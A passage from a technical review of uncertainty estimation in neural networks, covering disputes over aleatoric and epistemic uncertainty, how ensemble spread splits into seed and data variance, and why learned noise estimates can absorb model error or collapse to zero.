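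An observation can even increase the epistemic part. In Young's simplest example, the task is to predict one of two independent coin flips, and the other flip is the unknown quantity. Knowing the other flip would not help, so the uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. A sensor then shows whether the two coins match. The forecast is still even, but knowing the other flip would now determine the answer, so the uncertainty is entirely epistemic. The total stays at 0.693 nats. Here the observation changed only how the uncertainty is classified, and a user who saw the epistemic number rise might wrongly conclude that the model had become worse.

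### Conflicting definitions

Kirchhof and colleagues collect further cases in which published definitions contradict each other. In one, a model estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and its training has ruled out every value except 0 and 1. Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the remaining possibilities, which makes it as large as it can be in this case. Others define it by how many possibilities remain, which makes it close to zero.

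The spread follows the first of these definitions. If half the members predict 0 and half predict 1, their variance is 0.25. If their predictions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is only 0.083, although the data have ruled out far fewer possibilities. This seems reasonable for squared error, since predictions at the extremes are further apart, but a larger spread does not always mean that the data have ruled out less.

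The definitions also conflict when the model is too simple. Suppose the true relation is y = x² without noise, with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the model is a straight line. The best line is y = ⅓, and its average squared error is 0.089 however much data there is. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as the error of the best model of the chosen type, so they count the 0.089 as aleatoric. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic, because a more flexible model would remove it. A network's variance output includes such error in the noise estimate, as follows from the earlier formula for the best-fitting variance, so in practice an ensemble follows the first definition even if its user intends the second.

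Gruber and colleagues also object to adding the two kinds together, because even in linear regression, where the type of model is correct, the total uncertainty is not a sum of noise and estimation error. This is true of the width of an interval but not of the variance. Suppose someone estimates a constant from four outcomes with a noise variance of 4. The noise has a standard deviation of 2 and the estimate has a standard deviation of 1, but the combined standard deviation is 2.24, not 3. The variances do add up, as 4 + 1 = 5. However, the estimation error depends on the noise, so a mistake about the noise leads to a mistake about the estimation error, even though the formula has a separate term for each. With a noise variance of 16, the estimate would have a variance of 4 instead of 1.

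Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, attribute such contradictions to having only two words for more than two quantities. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists four that researchers need to keep apart: the uncertainty of a prediction, the amount by which more data would reduce it, the accuracy of the prediction, and the scatter of the outcomes. At input A in the earlier example, the ensemble's total variance of 4.06 measures the prediction's uncertainty, while the squared error, 8.41 if the true value is 13, measures its accuracy. Neither number measures how much the prediction would improve with more data.

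*Position* (2026) notes that many researchers still treat epistemic uncertainty as whatever is left after accounting for aleatoric uncertainty, which leads to competing interpretations. Kirchhof and colleagues do not want to abolish the two terms, but they recommend that anyone who uses them define them precisely and state which task the estimate should help with.

### Replies and what they concede

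Defenders of the distinction can answer that it is clear once the model and the inputs are fixed. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's basic case, the learner sees more data while the inputs, outcomes, type of model and source of the data stay the same. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* describes a similar defence from 2026, in which the reducible part of the uncertainty is relative to a stated setup. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point, following Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, that the two kinds are unambiguous only within a model of analysis.

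This reply deals with the unrecorded coin. The coin's variance of 1 is aleatoric for a model that receives only x, which is consistent with a model that also receives z having less noise. But neither label then describes the world on its own, so a noise estimate of 1 is not evidence that better measurements would be useless. The reply also doesn't settle whether the setup is a good one. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this doubt ontological uncertainty, which covers whether the variables, categories and type of model are adequate.

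Fixing the setup does not resolve Young's case, however, because the model and the inputs never change in that case. If the source of the data is also fixed, no further data can reveal the hidden bit, and the two definitions still conflict over it.

A defender can then say that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. One example from region 1 is enough to reduce the uncertainty about the hidden bit, so that uncertainty is epistemic by both definitions. Young accepts that this reading restores consistency, but argues that it gives up Kendall and Gal's definition as researchers use it. They often validate a method by showing that its epistemic estimate shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one widely used method has this decrease built into its formula. Both practices rely on the assumption that more of the same data reduces epistemic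 uncertainty.

Young makes the same complaint about active learning, but there it seems too broad. An algorithm that can request the outcome for any input could choose one in region 1 and learn the bit at once. The complaint holds if the algorithm must choose from a pool of inputs that all come from region 0.

Allowing any data at all also creates a problem for the defender, because very little would then remain aleatoric. A record of the coin flips is data too, and so are measurements of a rolling die. Young's three classes have the same problem, because they assume we already know which unknown quantity counts. If we count the unrecorded coin z, its variance of 1 moves from the aleatoric class to the class of uncertainty that only different data would remove.

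Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, reply to Kirchhof and colleagues more directly. Their method adjusts a trained ensemble of classifiers with two constants, one mainly for each kind of uncertainty, so it depends on a workable distinction between them. Like Huang and colleagues, they rely on the flexibility of large networks, arguing that the conflict over models that are too simple disappears when the models are expressive enough. In the example of y = x², a network would replace the straight line, leaving no error of 0.089 to classify. They consider predictions at the extremes and evenly spread predictions both very uncertain, and think it rarely matters in practice which show more epistemic uncertainty.

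Heiss and colleagues concede that the various formulas give different amounts, and that extra inputs can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Their example is a model that uses price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different results, and location would explain much of the difference. Gruber and colleagues' main objection to relying on flexible models is that a network of any size can use only the inputs it receives.

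A network that could represent the true relation may also fail to learn it from limited data, as in the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues. In Young's construction, a larger network would not help, because the examples from region 0 contain no information about the hidden bit.

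## How much predictions vary with the seed and how much with the data

The spread of an ordinary ensemble leaves out the data variance, and the share of the total variance it misses depends on how large the data variance is relative to the seed variance. If the data variance is a fifth of the seed variance, the spread misses a sixth of the total, and if it is twice the seed variance, the spread misses two thirds. A supporter of ensembles can therefore accept the decomposition that Jiménez and colleagues use and still argue that the spread captures most of the variance. Neither variance includes bias, which is a separate problem.

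### How to split the variance

The direct method, which Jiménez and colleagues used in their simulation, is to train models with several seeds on each of several training sets. The data variance is then the variance between the average predictions for each training set.

This method overestimates the data variance when there are few seeds. Suppose that there are five seeds, the seed variance is 1, and the training set has no effect. An average over five seeds still varies with the choice of seeds, so the averages for different training sets have a variance of 0.2. The variance between the five seeds, calculated with a divisor of five, is only 0.8 on average. The data variance then appears to be a quarter of the seed variance, even though it is zero. Subtracting the seed variance that remains in the averages corrects the error.

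Most researchers have only one training set. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, uses that set as a stand-in for the distribution it came from. It refits the model to many reweighted copies of the data and takes the variance of the predictions. In the classical version, an example's weight is the number of times it appears in a random resample, as in bagging. Another version gives every example a random positive weight from a Dirichlet distribution, so no example drops out completely.

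For instance, suppose the "model" is the average of four outcomes, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average squared distance from the mean is 5. The usual formula estimates the variance of the average as 5/3, the classical bootstrap gives 5/4, and Dirichlet weights give 5/5. With 1,000 outcomes the divisors would be 999, 1,000 and 1,001, so the choice would hardly matter.

A third version, the parametric bootstrap, keeps the inputs and draws new outcomes from the fitted model's mean and noise estimate. It leaves out the variation that comes from which inputs were in the training set.

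### Four classification tasks

Jain and Bates make the most detailed case that seeds matter more than data, in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. They study classifiers and measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, the difference between entropies that Young also used. Their first theorem connects the Bayesian version of this quantity to a variance. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, and with many training examples, the mutual information is approximately

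Var(p̂) / (2p(1 − p))

where Var(p̂) is the variance of the estimated probability over new training sets. The same variance counts for more when the outcome is nearly certain. A standard deviation of 0.05 gives 0.005 nats at p = 0.5 and 0.026 nats at p = 0.95.

According to the second theorem, the ratio of the mutual information between bootstrap fits to the Bayesian value tends to 1 as the data grow. With enough data, the posterior is nearly a Gaussian centred on the best-fitting weights, and the bootstrap fits scatter around that point with the same covariance. In a demonstration with a two-parameter logistic regression, 100 bootstrap fits looked very similar to 100 draws from the posterior.

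Jain and Bates then split the bootstrap measure into a part due to reweighting the data and a part due to the seed. For each of four tasks, they trained an ordinary ensemble of ten networks and another ten networks on each of ten reweighted copies of the data. For ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million images, they used four instead of ten. They trained the networks for the two general image tasks from scratch and started the skin-lesion and news classifiers from networks that other researchers had already trained.

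| Task | Training examples | Data part ÷ seed part | Ordinary ensemble ÷ seed part | Rank correlation, ensemble and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 50,000 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet images | 1,280,000 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 120,000 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The ratios are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs. They imply that the seed accounted for roughly 65 to 83 per cent of the bootstrap measure. The ordinary ensemble's spread was close in size to the part due to the seed and ranked the inputs in nearly the same order.

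The true data parts are probably even smaller. Jain and Bates used plain averages, and mutual information behaves like a variance when disagreement is small. So even if the data had no effect, equal numbers of seeds and reweighted copies would give a ratio of about 0.1 for ten seeds and 0.25 for four. Subtracting these amounts leaves ratios of roughly 0.1, 0.25, 0.45 and 0.3.

The argument connecting ensembles to Bayesian uncertainty is weaker than the experiments. The theorems assume that only one set of weights fits best and that training finds it. In that case the seed has no effect, and the bootstrap measure comes entirely from the data. The networks in the experiments clearly violated this assumption, since most of their disagreement came from the seed. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumption is doubtful for neural networks, yet conclude that ensembles work by capturing the larger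 part of an asymptotically correct Bayesian estimate. The results show that the seed part is larger on these tasks, but not that its size matches what it would be under a Bayesian posterior.

They also suggest that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. They overlook that more data can also reduce the seed variance, as it did in the simulation by Jiménez and colleagues.

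### Regression on simulated and real data

None of these four tasks is regression, and the labels of everyday images contain little noise. Noisy outcomes had a much larger effect in the experiments of Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022), in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*. To have a known true function, they fitted a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to a real dataset about protein structure and used its predictions as that function. They took the noise variance from a second forest. With both, they could generate any number of new outcomes for the same inputs.

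They trained 50 networks on the same set of outcomes and another 50 each on a different set. The variance among the first 50 estimates the seed variance, and the extra variance among the second 50 comes from the noise in the outcomes. With fewer than about 5,000 training examples, the noise contributed more than the seed. Its contribution was still significant with much more data, because it fell roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples, instead of the 1/N that classical theory predicts.

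Sluijterman and colleagues made a similar comparison on four other simulated datasets.

| Dataset | Total variance | Seed variance | Remainder, due to outcomes | Remainder ÷ seed variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.44 | 1.52 | 0.92 | 0.6 |
| Concrete | 13.03 | 6.45 | 6.58 | 1.0 |
| Energy | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.8 |
| Kin8nm | 0.0027 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.6 |

On these datasets, an ordinary ensemble would miss between 37 and 50 per cent of the variance. The figure of 5,000 is not a general threshold, because seed variance was the larger part on the Boston dataset, which has only about 500 examples.

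Jiménez and colleagues got a result closer to that of Jain and Bates on a real regression problem. In *Position*, the 2026 revision of their paper, they predicted the log duration of New York taxi journeys. The dataset was large enough to divide into 100 separate training sets of 12,067 journeys, so they didn't need a bootstrap. They trained five networks on each set. Their results imply a total variance of 0.0129, of which 0.0096 came from the seed and 0.0033 from the data. The spread of an ordinary ensemble was 0.0083, which is close to the seed variance and about 64 per cent of the total.

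With five seeds, plain averages would have counted some of the seed variance as data variance. If the researchers did not correct for this, the data variance was only about 0.0009. Jiménez and colleagues note that the split depends on the set-up, since larger training sets would normally have reduced the data variance. Omitting the correction would matter little for forecasting a single journey, because the noise estimate was 0.12, dozens of times the data variance.

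In a much larger experiment, Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how networks varied in overall error rather than in their predictions. For *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, they trained about 46,000 networks that take a whole function as input and predict another function, a type engineers use to replace slow physical simulations. For each design, they trained networks from 15 sets of starting weights on each of 50 training sets with noise-free outcomes. The starting weights often explained the largest share of the variance in overall error.

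This does not mean that they explained most of the variance in individual predictions, because a change of training set may improve some predictions and worsen others, leaving the overall error nearly unchanged. Yen and colleagues found that an ensemble trained on one dataset could estimate the distribution of overall errors well and still be unreliable for individual test functions. They conclude that varying only the starting weights can underestimate the uncertainty.

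### Confidence intervals that use both parts

Averaging an ensemble's members reduces only the seed variance, so the data variance makes up a larger share of the variance of the ensemble's mean than of a single network's prediction. If the data variance is half the seed variance, its share is a third for one network but 71 per cent for a five-member average. A confidence interval for the true value therefore needs separate estimates of the two variances.

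Sluijterman and colleagues estimate the part due to noisy outcomes by repeating only the end of training. They save each ensemble member 70 per cent of the way through training, then finish training it. Next, they draw new outcomes from the trained member's predicted mean and variance, return to the saved network, and repeat the last 30 per cent of training on the new outcomes. Because this retraining starts late, the network is likely to reach a slightly shifted version of the same solution, so the change in its prediction reflects the new outcomes and depends very little on the seed. The average squared change estimates the missing variance, and the method adds about 30 per cent to training time.

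They tested 80 per cent confidence intervals on eight simulated datasets, with 100 new sets of outcomes for each. On seven of the eight, their intervals came closer than those of ordinary ensembles to covering the true value at the intended rate. On the concrete data, the typical gap between actual and intended coverage at an input fell from about 29 percentage points to 16. Their intervals still failed at some inputs where the networks were strongly biased.

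Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, take the opposite route and remove the seed's effect. For a very wide network, the trained prediction is

h(x) = s(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + cI)⁻¹ (y − s)

Here s(x) is the untrained network's prediction, s lists its predictions at the training inputs, y lists the outcomes, K and k(x) come from the neural tangent kernel, and c is a small constant that penalises large changes to the weights. The seed affects only s(x) and s. If a second network starts from the same weights and trains on outcomes of zero, its prediction is the same expression without y. Subtracting this from the first network's prediction leaves k(x)ᵀ(K + cI)⁻¹y, which is the same for every seed.

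The linear model with two weights shows why this works. The member that started with w₂ = −1.2 predicted 0.8 at (1, 1). If it starts again from the same initial weights and trains on an outcome of 0, it learns w₁ = 0 and keeps w₂ = −1.2, so it predicts −1.2. The difference between the two predictions is 2, and it is the same for every other member.

That leaves only the data variance, which Huang and colleagues estimate either by splitting the data into four batches and comparing the corrected predictions, or by refitting to four bootstrap resamples. The table shows how often their 95 per cent intervals contained the true value. Each range covers several test cases, with 100 repetitions per case for the simulated functions and 40 for the real datasets.

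| Data | Batches | Bootstrap | Monte Carlo dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulated function | 95–99% | 97–100% | 86–99% |
| Second simulated function | 94–100% | 94–100% | 85–99% |
| Boston, concrete and energy data with added noise | 97.5–100% | 92.5–100% | 67.5–90% |

These are good results, though coverage near 100 per cent suggests that many intervals were wider than necessary. The conditions were also favourable. The simulated noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001, each simulated case tested one input in the middle of the range, and each hidden layer had 32 times as many units as there were training examples. On the real datasets, the recorded outcome was treated as the true value.

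The same experiments give some indication of how large the seed variance was. On the first simulated function, removing the seed's effect reduced the average squared error of a single network by 34 to 45 per cent with 128 training examples, and by 76 to 87 per cent with 1,024. The seed accounted for a larger share of the error with more data, but the networks were also wider, so either change could be the cause.

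### Ensembles whose members train on different data

A simpler idea is to give each member its own bootstrap resample, so that the spread reflects both the seed and the data. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) recommends interpreting the type of uncertainty in an ensemble according to what varies between its members. But Sluijterman and colleagues found that bootstrapped ensembles often had prediction errors about 20 per cent larger, because each member learned from fewer distinct examples. On the taxi data, resampling did not increase the spread, which was 0.0082 compared with 0.0083 for the ordinary ensemble.

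It is also worth checking which kind of ensemble an applied study used. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) reviewed studies that use ensembles to outline organs or lesions in medical images. Seven of the ten that claimed to use deep ensembles had trained each member on a different part of the data, through cross-validation. When the paper compared the two kinds on three datasets, ordinary ensembles were about as accurate as cross-validation ensembles and better calibrated, but the cross-validation ensembles' uncertainty matched disagreement between human experts better on two of the three. At least for images, then, including data variation in the spread does not always make the uncertainty estimate more useful.

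### What could reconcile the results

In the linear model, suppose that all n training examples are at (1, 0) and that their outcomes have noise variance σ². Training sets w₁ to the average outcome and leaves w₂ at its starting value, which has variance α². At (1, 1), the data variance is σ²/n and the seed variance is α². If σ² is 4 and α² is 1, the data variance is four times the seed variance with one example, equal to it with four, and 1/25 of it with 100. In real networks, the seed variance also falls as data accumulate, so the ratio may change much more slowly.

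Noise could explain a good part of the disagreement. The seed had a large effect in the experiments of Yen and colleagues, which had no noise, and in those of Huang and colleagues, which had almost none. Sluijterman and colleagues used forests of trees at most three levels deep as the true functions. Such forests probably leave much of the variation in the real outcomes unexplained, and the simulation treats all the unexplained variation as noise.

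The networks also differed in size. Those for the taxi data had ten hidden layers of 300 units and about 820,000 weights, or about 68 per training example. Those for the protein data had three hidden layers of 40, 30 and 20 units and fewer than 3,000 weights for 5,000 training examples, or less than one per example. A small network has fewer ways to fit the same data, which would reduce the seed's effect on its predictions.

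Sluijterman and colleagues resampled only the outcomes, while the taxi experiment also varied the inputs. This difference cannot explain the conflict, because varying the inputs would normally have made the data variance in Sluijterman and colleagues' experiment even larger.

An experiment that varies these factors one at a time could settle the question for regression. It would use a known function and draw, say, 20 sets of inputs, ten sets of outcomes for each set of inputs, and ten seeds for each set of outcomes. The variance at each test input would split into parts due to inputs, outcomes and seeds, with a correction for the limited number of draws. This would take 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset size, noise level and network size. Three values of each factor would take 54,000 networks, not many more than Yen and colleagues trained.

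## Whether the noise estimate is free of model error

Splitting a forecast's variance into noise and model uncertainty requires accurate estimates of both. Even a perfectly fitted variance output includes the squared error of the predicted mean, as the earlier formula for the best-fitting variance shows. Training can also miss that best fit, leaving the noise estimate far too large or close to zero.

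### How early errors become noise

Let v be the variance that a network predicts for one example. Leaving out the constant, the Gaussian loss is

L = ½ log v + (y − μ)² / (2v)

Only the second term contains the mean, and its derivative is

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) / v

Each training step moves the mean towards the outcome in proportion to this gradient. If the loss were half the squared error, the gradient would be μ − y, so training with the likelihood divides each example's effect on the mean by its predicted variance.

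Suppose that the mean is 0.1 too high at two examples, and that the network predicts a variance of 0.0001 for one and 0.08 for the other. The gradients are 1,000 and 1.25, so the example with the larger variance has 800 times less influence. This is sensible if the outcome is that noisy. But early in training, the predicted variance is also large wherever the network has not yet learned the curve. Examples there lose their influence, so the mean improves slowly, and the remaining errors keep the variance high, which means the noise estimate includes model error.

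Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, using the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The two variances above come from this example: the noise variance is 0.0001, and a flat line through the curve has an average squared error of 0.08. A network trained on squared error learned the curve in about 100,000 updates, while one trained on the likelihood was still missing part of it after 10 million updates. The second network first found roughly the best straight line, and its predicted variance grew to match the errors. Since the outcomes lay about equally above and below the line, their effects on the fit cancelled out.

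The true mean still minimises the expected loss, so the fault lies in how training proceeds. The fault persisted with other optimisers and network designs. An ensemble does not correct it, because if all the networks have stalled, the average of their variances is also inflated.

The fault can also affect the examples that matter most. On data about the motion of a sliding object, Seitzer and colleagues found that the likelihood led the network to ignore some examples, which contained the physical interactions most important to predict, and give them a high variance.

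### Reweighting the loss

The remedy that Seitzer and colleagues propose is to multiply each example's loss by v^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1. Training treats this factor as a constant, so the network cannot reduce the loss by changing it. The gradient becomes

(μ − y) / v^(1−β)

For the two examples with an error of 0.1, this gives the following gradients.

| β | Gradient at v = 0.0001 | Gradient at v = 0.08 | Ratio |
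|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary likelihood) | 1,000 | 1.25 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.35 | 28 |
| 1 (same as squared error) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

Seitzer and colleagues found that 0.5 was generally the best compromise between accurate means and a good likelihood.

*CAAL* instead trains the mean on squared error and the variance on the likelihood, without letting the variance's loss change the mean output. How reweighting compared with this method and with the ordinary likelihood depended on how the active-learning algorithm chose new examples. When it chose them by spread alone, the networks explained at best 72.1 per cent of the variation in the outcome with the ordinary likelihood, 74.0 per cent with reweighting (β = 0.5) and 73.7 per cent with separate losses. When it also avoided examples with a high noise estimate, the figures were 73.0, 71.4 and 76.2 per cent.

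It is also unclear how common the fault is. Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues generally did not see it in their experiments (*Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, 2026). Many existing methods did well on several kinds of data if training continued until the mean stopped improving and a separate dataset was available to correct the scale of the variances.

### How an exact fit removes the noise

Without that separate dataset, Jordahn and colleagues found the opposite problem, with predicted variances close to zero. The derivative of the loss with respect to the variance explains why:

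∂L/∂v = 1/(2v) − (y − μ)²/(2v²)

If a network fits a training outcome exactly, the second term disappears. The gradient is then always positive and grows as the variance shrinks, so training keeps lowering the variance. The loss at that example is ½ log v, which has no lower limit. It is −2.3 for a variance of 0.01 and −4.6 for 0.0001. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues added a small minimum variance, which prevents an infinite loss, but a noise estimate of one millionth is no more useful than zero.

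Yi and Bessa (2026), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, prove that the loss for a single example has no finite point at which both derivatives are zero. The derivative for the mean is zero only when μ = y, and the derivative for the variance is then positive. They conclude that training the two outputs together drifts towards an exact fit with zero variance. That conclusion is too general, because the proof treats each example on its own. A network that is too smooth to pass through every outcome must give neighbouring examples similar means and variances, and its loss then has a minimum where the variance equals their average squared error. The conclusion does hold for overparameterized models trained to an exact fit.

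In *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023) varied the weight penalties on two networks, one predicting the mean and the other the variance. With almost no penalty, the predicted mean passed through every outcome and the predicted variance vanished. With slightly more penalty on the mean network, the predicted mean became flat and the predicted variance included all the variation in the outcome. When both penalties were weak, this change was abrupt, so a small change in a training setting can move the noise estimate from nearly zero to nearly the whole variance of the outcome.

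### Fitting the variance on held-out data

To prevent the collapse, Jordahn and colleagues train the network to predict only the mean, freeze it, and then fit the variance on examples the network has not seen. The variance is a simple function of the network's intermediate layers as well as its last one. They include the intermediate layers because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information about the noise. If the mean depends on one input and the noise on another, for example, the last layer may retain nothing about the second input.

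On a dataset of small molecules, this usually gave a better likelihood than training both outputs together. The average negative log-likelihood for a molecule's energy at absolute zero was −3.46, compared with −2.98 for the best competing method. The result was worse for polarisability, at −1.04 compared with −1.40.

Fitting the variance on held-out data keeps it from falling to zero, but the estimate still includes model error. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the true relation is nearly flat, and a network fits every training outcome exactly. At a new input, its prediction is the outcome of the nearest training example, including that example's noise. The prediction then has an error variance of 1, and the noise in the new outcome adds another 1, so the average squared error on held-out data is 2. The fitted variance would be 0 on the training data and 2 on held-out data, twice the noise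 variance. The held-out estimate is correct as a total variance, but half of it is model error.

### A loss that is lowest at zero variance

The variance can also collapse because the code uses the wrong loss. RWM-U is a learned simulator of a four-legged robot that engineers can use to train a walking program without a physics simulator. Each of its five outputs gives a mean and a variance for the robot's next state, and its developers wrote that the learned variance captures aleatoric uncertainty effectively.

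Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released code and found that its loss is not a likelihood. The code draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and measures the squared error of that sample. The sample can be written as μ + σe, where e is a random number with mean zero and variance 1. The cross term averages to zero, so the expected loss is

E[(μ + σe − y)²] = (μ − y)² + σ²

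This expected loss is lowest when σ is zero, whatever the data. If the predicted mean is off by 2, the loss is 4 with a variance of zero and 8 with a variance of 4. But the Gaussian likelihood is highest at a variance of 4, as in the earlier example.

Singh trained the released variance output on artificial data whose noise varied 25-fold between inputs. With the released loss, the estimate was 22 times smaller than the true noise and did not vary with it. With a likelihood option that the developers had included but not used, the ratio of the estimate to the true noise averaged 0.98. In the released model itself, the predicted standard deviation was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step-ahead prediction error.

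The loss pushes the noise estimate towards zero even in a very noisy environment, so the small values are not evidence that the robot's environment has little randomness, as RWM-U's developers had concluded. Singh's second paper, *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), reports that training with the likelihood instead stopped the collapse on the robot data but gave almost the same variance for every input.

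This fault did not affect the walking program, because RWM-U penalises only the spread and never uses the noise estimate. The spread has separate problems of scale. The error in the loss also seems rare. Of 13 public code bases that Singh inspected, ten had the same kind of variance output, but only one had an option to train it this way.

### Tests against known noise

Most regression datasets do not include the true noise, so researchers usually check a noise estimate by adding noise of their own. Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024), in *DeepUQ*, did this with ensembles of ten networks trained with the reweighted loss at β = 0.5. One task was a straight-line relation with 90,000 training examples, and the other was to predict the total brightness of simulated galaxies from 4,500 small images. They added noise to either the outcomes or the inputs, at three levels corresponding to standard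 deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 in the outcome.

The noise estimate rose with the amount of added noise in all 12 experiments, but it matched the true value in only seven. It was slightly too high for the straight line at the lowest noise level and least accurate for images with noisy pixels.

If the noise estimate contains some model error, it should be too high by a larger proportion where the noise is low. An error of 0.005 in the mean would raise an estimated standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.0112, or by 12 per cent, but would hardly change an estimate of 0.1.

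The count of seven depends on an unusual criterion. Nevin and colleagues accepted an experiment if the true value was within one standard deviation of the average estimate, where the standard deviation measured how much the estimates varied between test inputs. Widely scattered estimates can therefore pass when estimates that are all slightly wrong in the same way fail. The true value for noisy images is also debatable, because they calculated it by adding up the noise in all the pixels, and a network that recognises a galaxy's shape might predict its brightness more precisely than a plain sum would. The noise was Gaussian and the same at every input, so these tests were easier than many real problems.

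### Training the mean and the variance in turn

Yi and Bessa train the mean and noise estimates separately. They first train a network to predict the mean, using squared error, and then train a second network on the first one's squared errors. If the mean is right and the noise is Gaussian, a squared error follows a Gamma distribution whose average is the noise variance, so the second network uses a Gamma likelihood. Finally, they train a Bayesian neural network, or an ensemble, with the noise estimate held fixed. This gives a new mean and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, and they can repeat the last two steps.

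The test of the noise estimate uses simulations of the stress in a material as it deforms. For each test input, 100 random simulations gave the true mean and the true noise. The table compares training the variance network with the Gaussian likelihood reweighted with β = 0.5 and with the Gamma likelihood. The distance to the truth combines the errors in the mean and in the noise's standard deviation.

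| Training sequences | Error of the mean, Gaussian | Error of the mean, Gamma | Distance to the truth, Gaussian | Distance to the truth, Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.7% | 15.1% | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| 400 | 9.0% | 6.6% | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 4.8% | 0.010 | 0.007 |

The Gamma likelihood was clearly better, but some of its advantage in the last two columns comes from the more accurate mean, so these figures do not show how much the noise estimate itself improved.

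Networks trained jointly as an ensemble overestimated the noise and needed more than 600 sequences to reach comparable coverage and likelihood. But a single network trained with the reweighted likelihood came about as close to the truth as the full method.

A second test used photographs of faces, each with age estimates from several people, whose disagreement served as the true noise. The new method came closer to the true noise, with a distance of 13.5 compared with 18.6 for a single network with the reweighted loss. No method was reliable, and the new method's intervals covered 55 per cent of the true values instead of the intended 95 per cent.

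On five of eight standard regression datasets, training the mean and the noise estimate in turn gave an ensemble a better likelihood than training them jointly. On the other three, the likelihood was worse. Yi and Bessa also prove that their noise estimate still includes the squared error of the mean, so training in turn can reduce the model error in that estimate only by making the mean more accurate.

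### Ensembles of quantile regressors

A quantile regressor can also estimate the noise without a variance. It predicts a value that a given share of outcomes should fall below. For the 95th percentile, for instance, the training loss is 0.95 per unit of error when the outcome is above the prediction and 0.05 per unit when it is below. The average loss is lowest when 5 per cent of outcomes are above the prediction. The distance between a high and a low percentile measures the noise, and the disagreement between members measures the model uncertainty.

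This loss does not require Gaussian noise. It also does not divide an example's influence on training by a variance, so a wide interval does not stop the network from learning from that example. But a network that fits every training outcome exactly can set both percentiles equal to each outcome and reach zero loss, so the interval can still collapse to zero width.

Ansari, Seidel and Babaei (2025), in *Uncertainty separation via ensemble quantile regression*, found that noise and model uncertainty can each be mistaken for the other. In a toy problem, two regions lacked data and two had noisy outcomes, but the ensemble's members disagreed in all four. Each member trained on only part of the data and, where its sample was small, fitted the noise in that sample. In another problem, networks predicted the position of a robot arm's tip from the angles of its joints. The data had no noise, but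 the ensemble estimated noise in a range of one joint's angles that was left out of the training data.

They address this by collecting more data wherever either estimate is high, retraining, and repeating. Uncertainty that disappears was epistemic, and they attribute whatever remains to noise. In the toy problem, only the noisy regions remained uncertain after two rounds, and the uncertainty about the robot arm disappeared after four.

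This works well with a simulator that can supply an outcome for any input. It helps less when measurements are expensive, because the user has to collect the data before learning whether they were worth collecting. What remains may also be bias if the network cannot learn the relation even from a lot of data.

### Whether the two estimates rise and fall together

If the noise estimate contains model error, it should tend to be high where the spread is high. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which covers regression on optical pulse measurements, warns that the estimates of noise and model uncertainty from the law of total variance are significantly correlated. In regression on images, Yi and Bessa found that both estimates rose when the test images differed from the training images, although only the estimate of model uncertainty should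 have.

The noise estimate can correlate with model uncertainty even if it contains no model error. The pulse study notes that noisy cases are often rarer in the training data, so model uncertainty is higher for them. Noise also makes the mean harder to learn, because it increases the data variance. A correlation is therefore evidence of contamination only if it is stronger than these two causes would produce.

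The most detailed measurements come from classification. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 12 methods that use entropy to divide uncertainty into noise and model uncertainty, including deep ensembles. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for every method, where 1 means both rank the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12.

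One study used disagreement between human annotators as the true noise and compared it with the models' epistemic estimates. The correlations were at most 0.45, which the study treats as the unavoidable part of the correlation. Two estimates from unrelated methods had a correlation of only 0.15, so the images alone do not make the two agree. But the figures of 0.78 and 0.93 may not hold for regression, where the model predicts the variance through a separate output.

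In active learning, *CAAL* multiplies the spread by a factor that falls as the noise estimate rises, so if that estimate contains model error, the rule will avoid some of the inputs where the model has most to learn. The rule still did better than the spread alone in the atmospheric experiments, so the noise estimate was useful. But when only the examples with the lowest noise estimates were chosen, the model explained at best 61.8 per cent of the variation in the outcome, compared with 73.1 per cent when examples were chosen at random.

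### What would show that an estimate is clean

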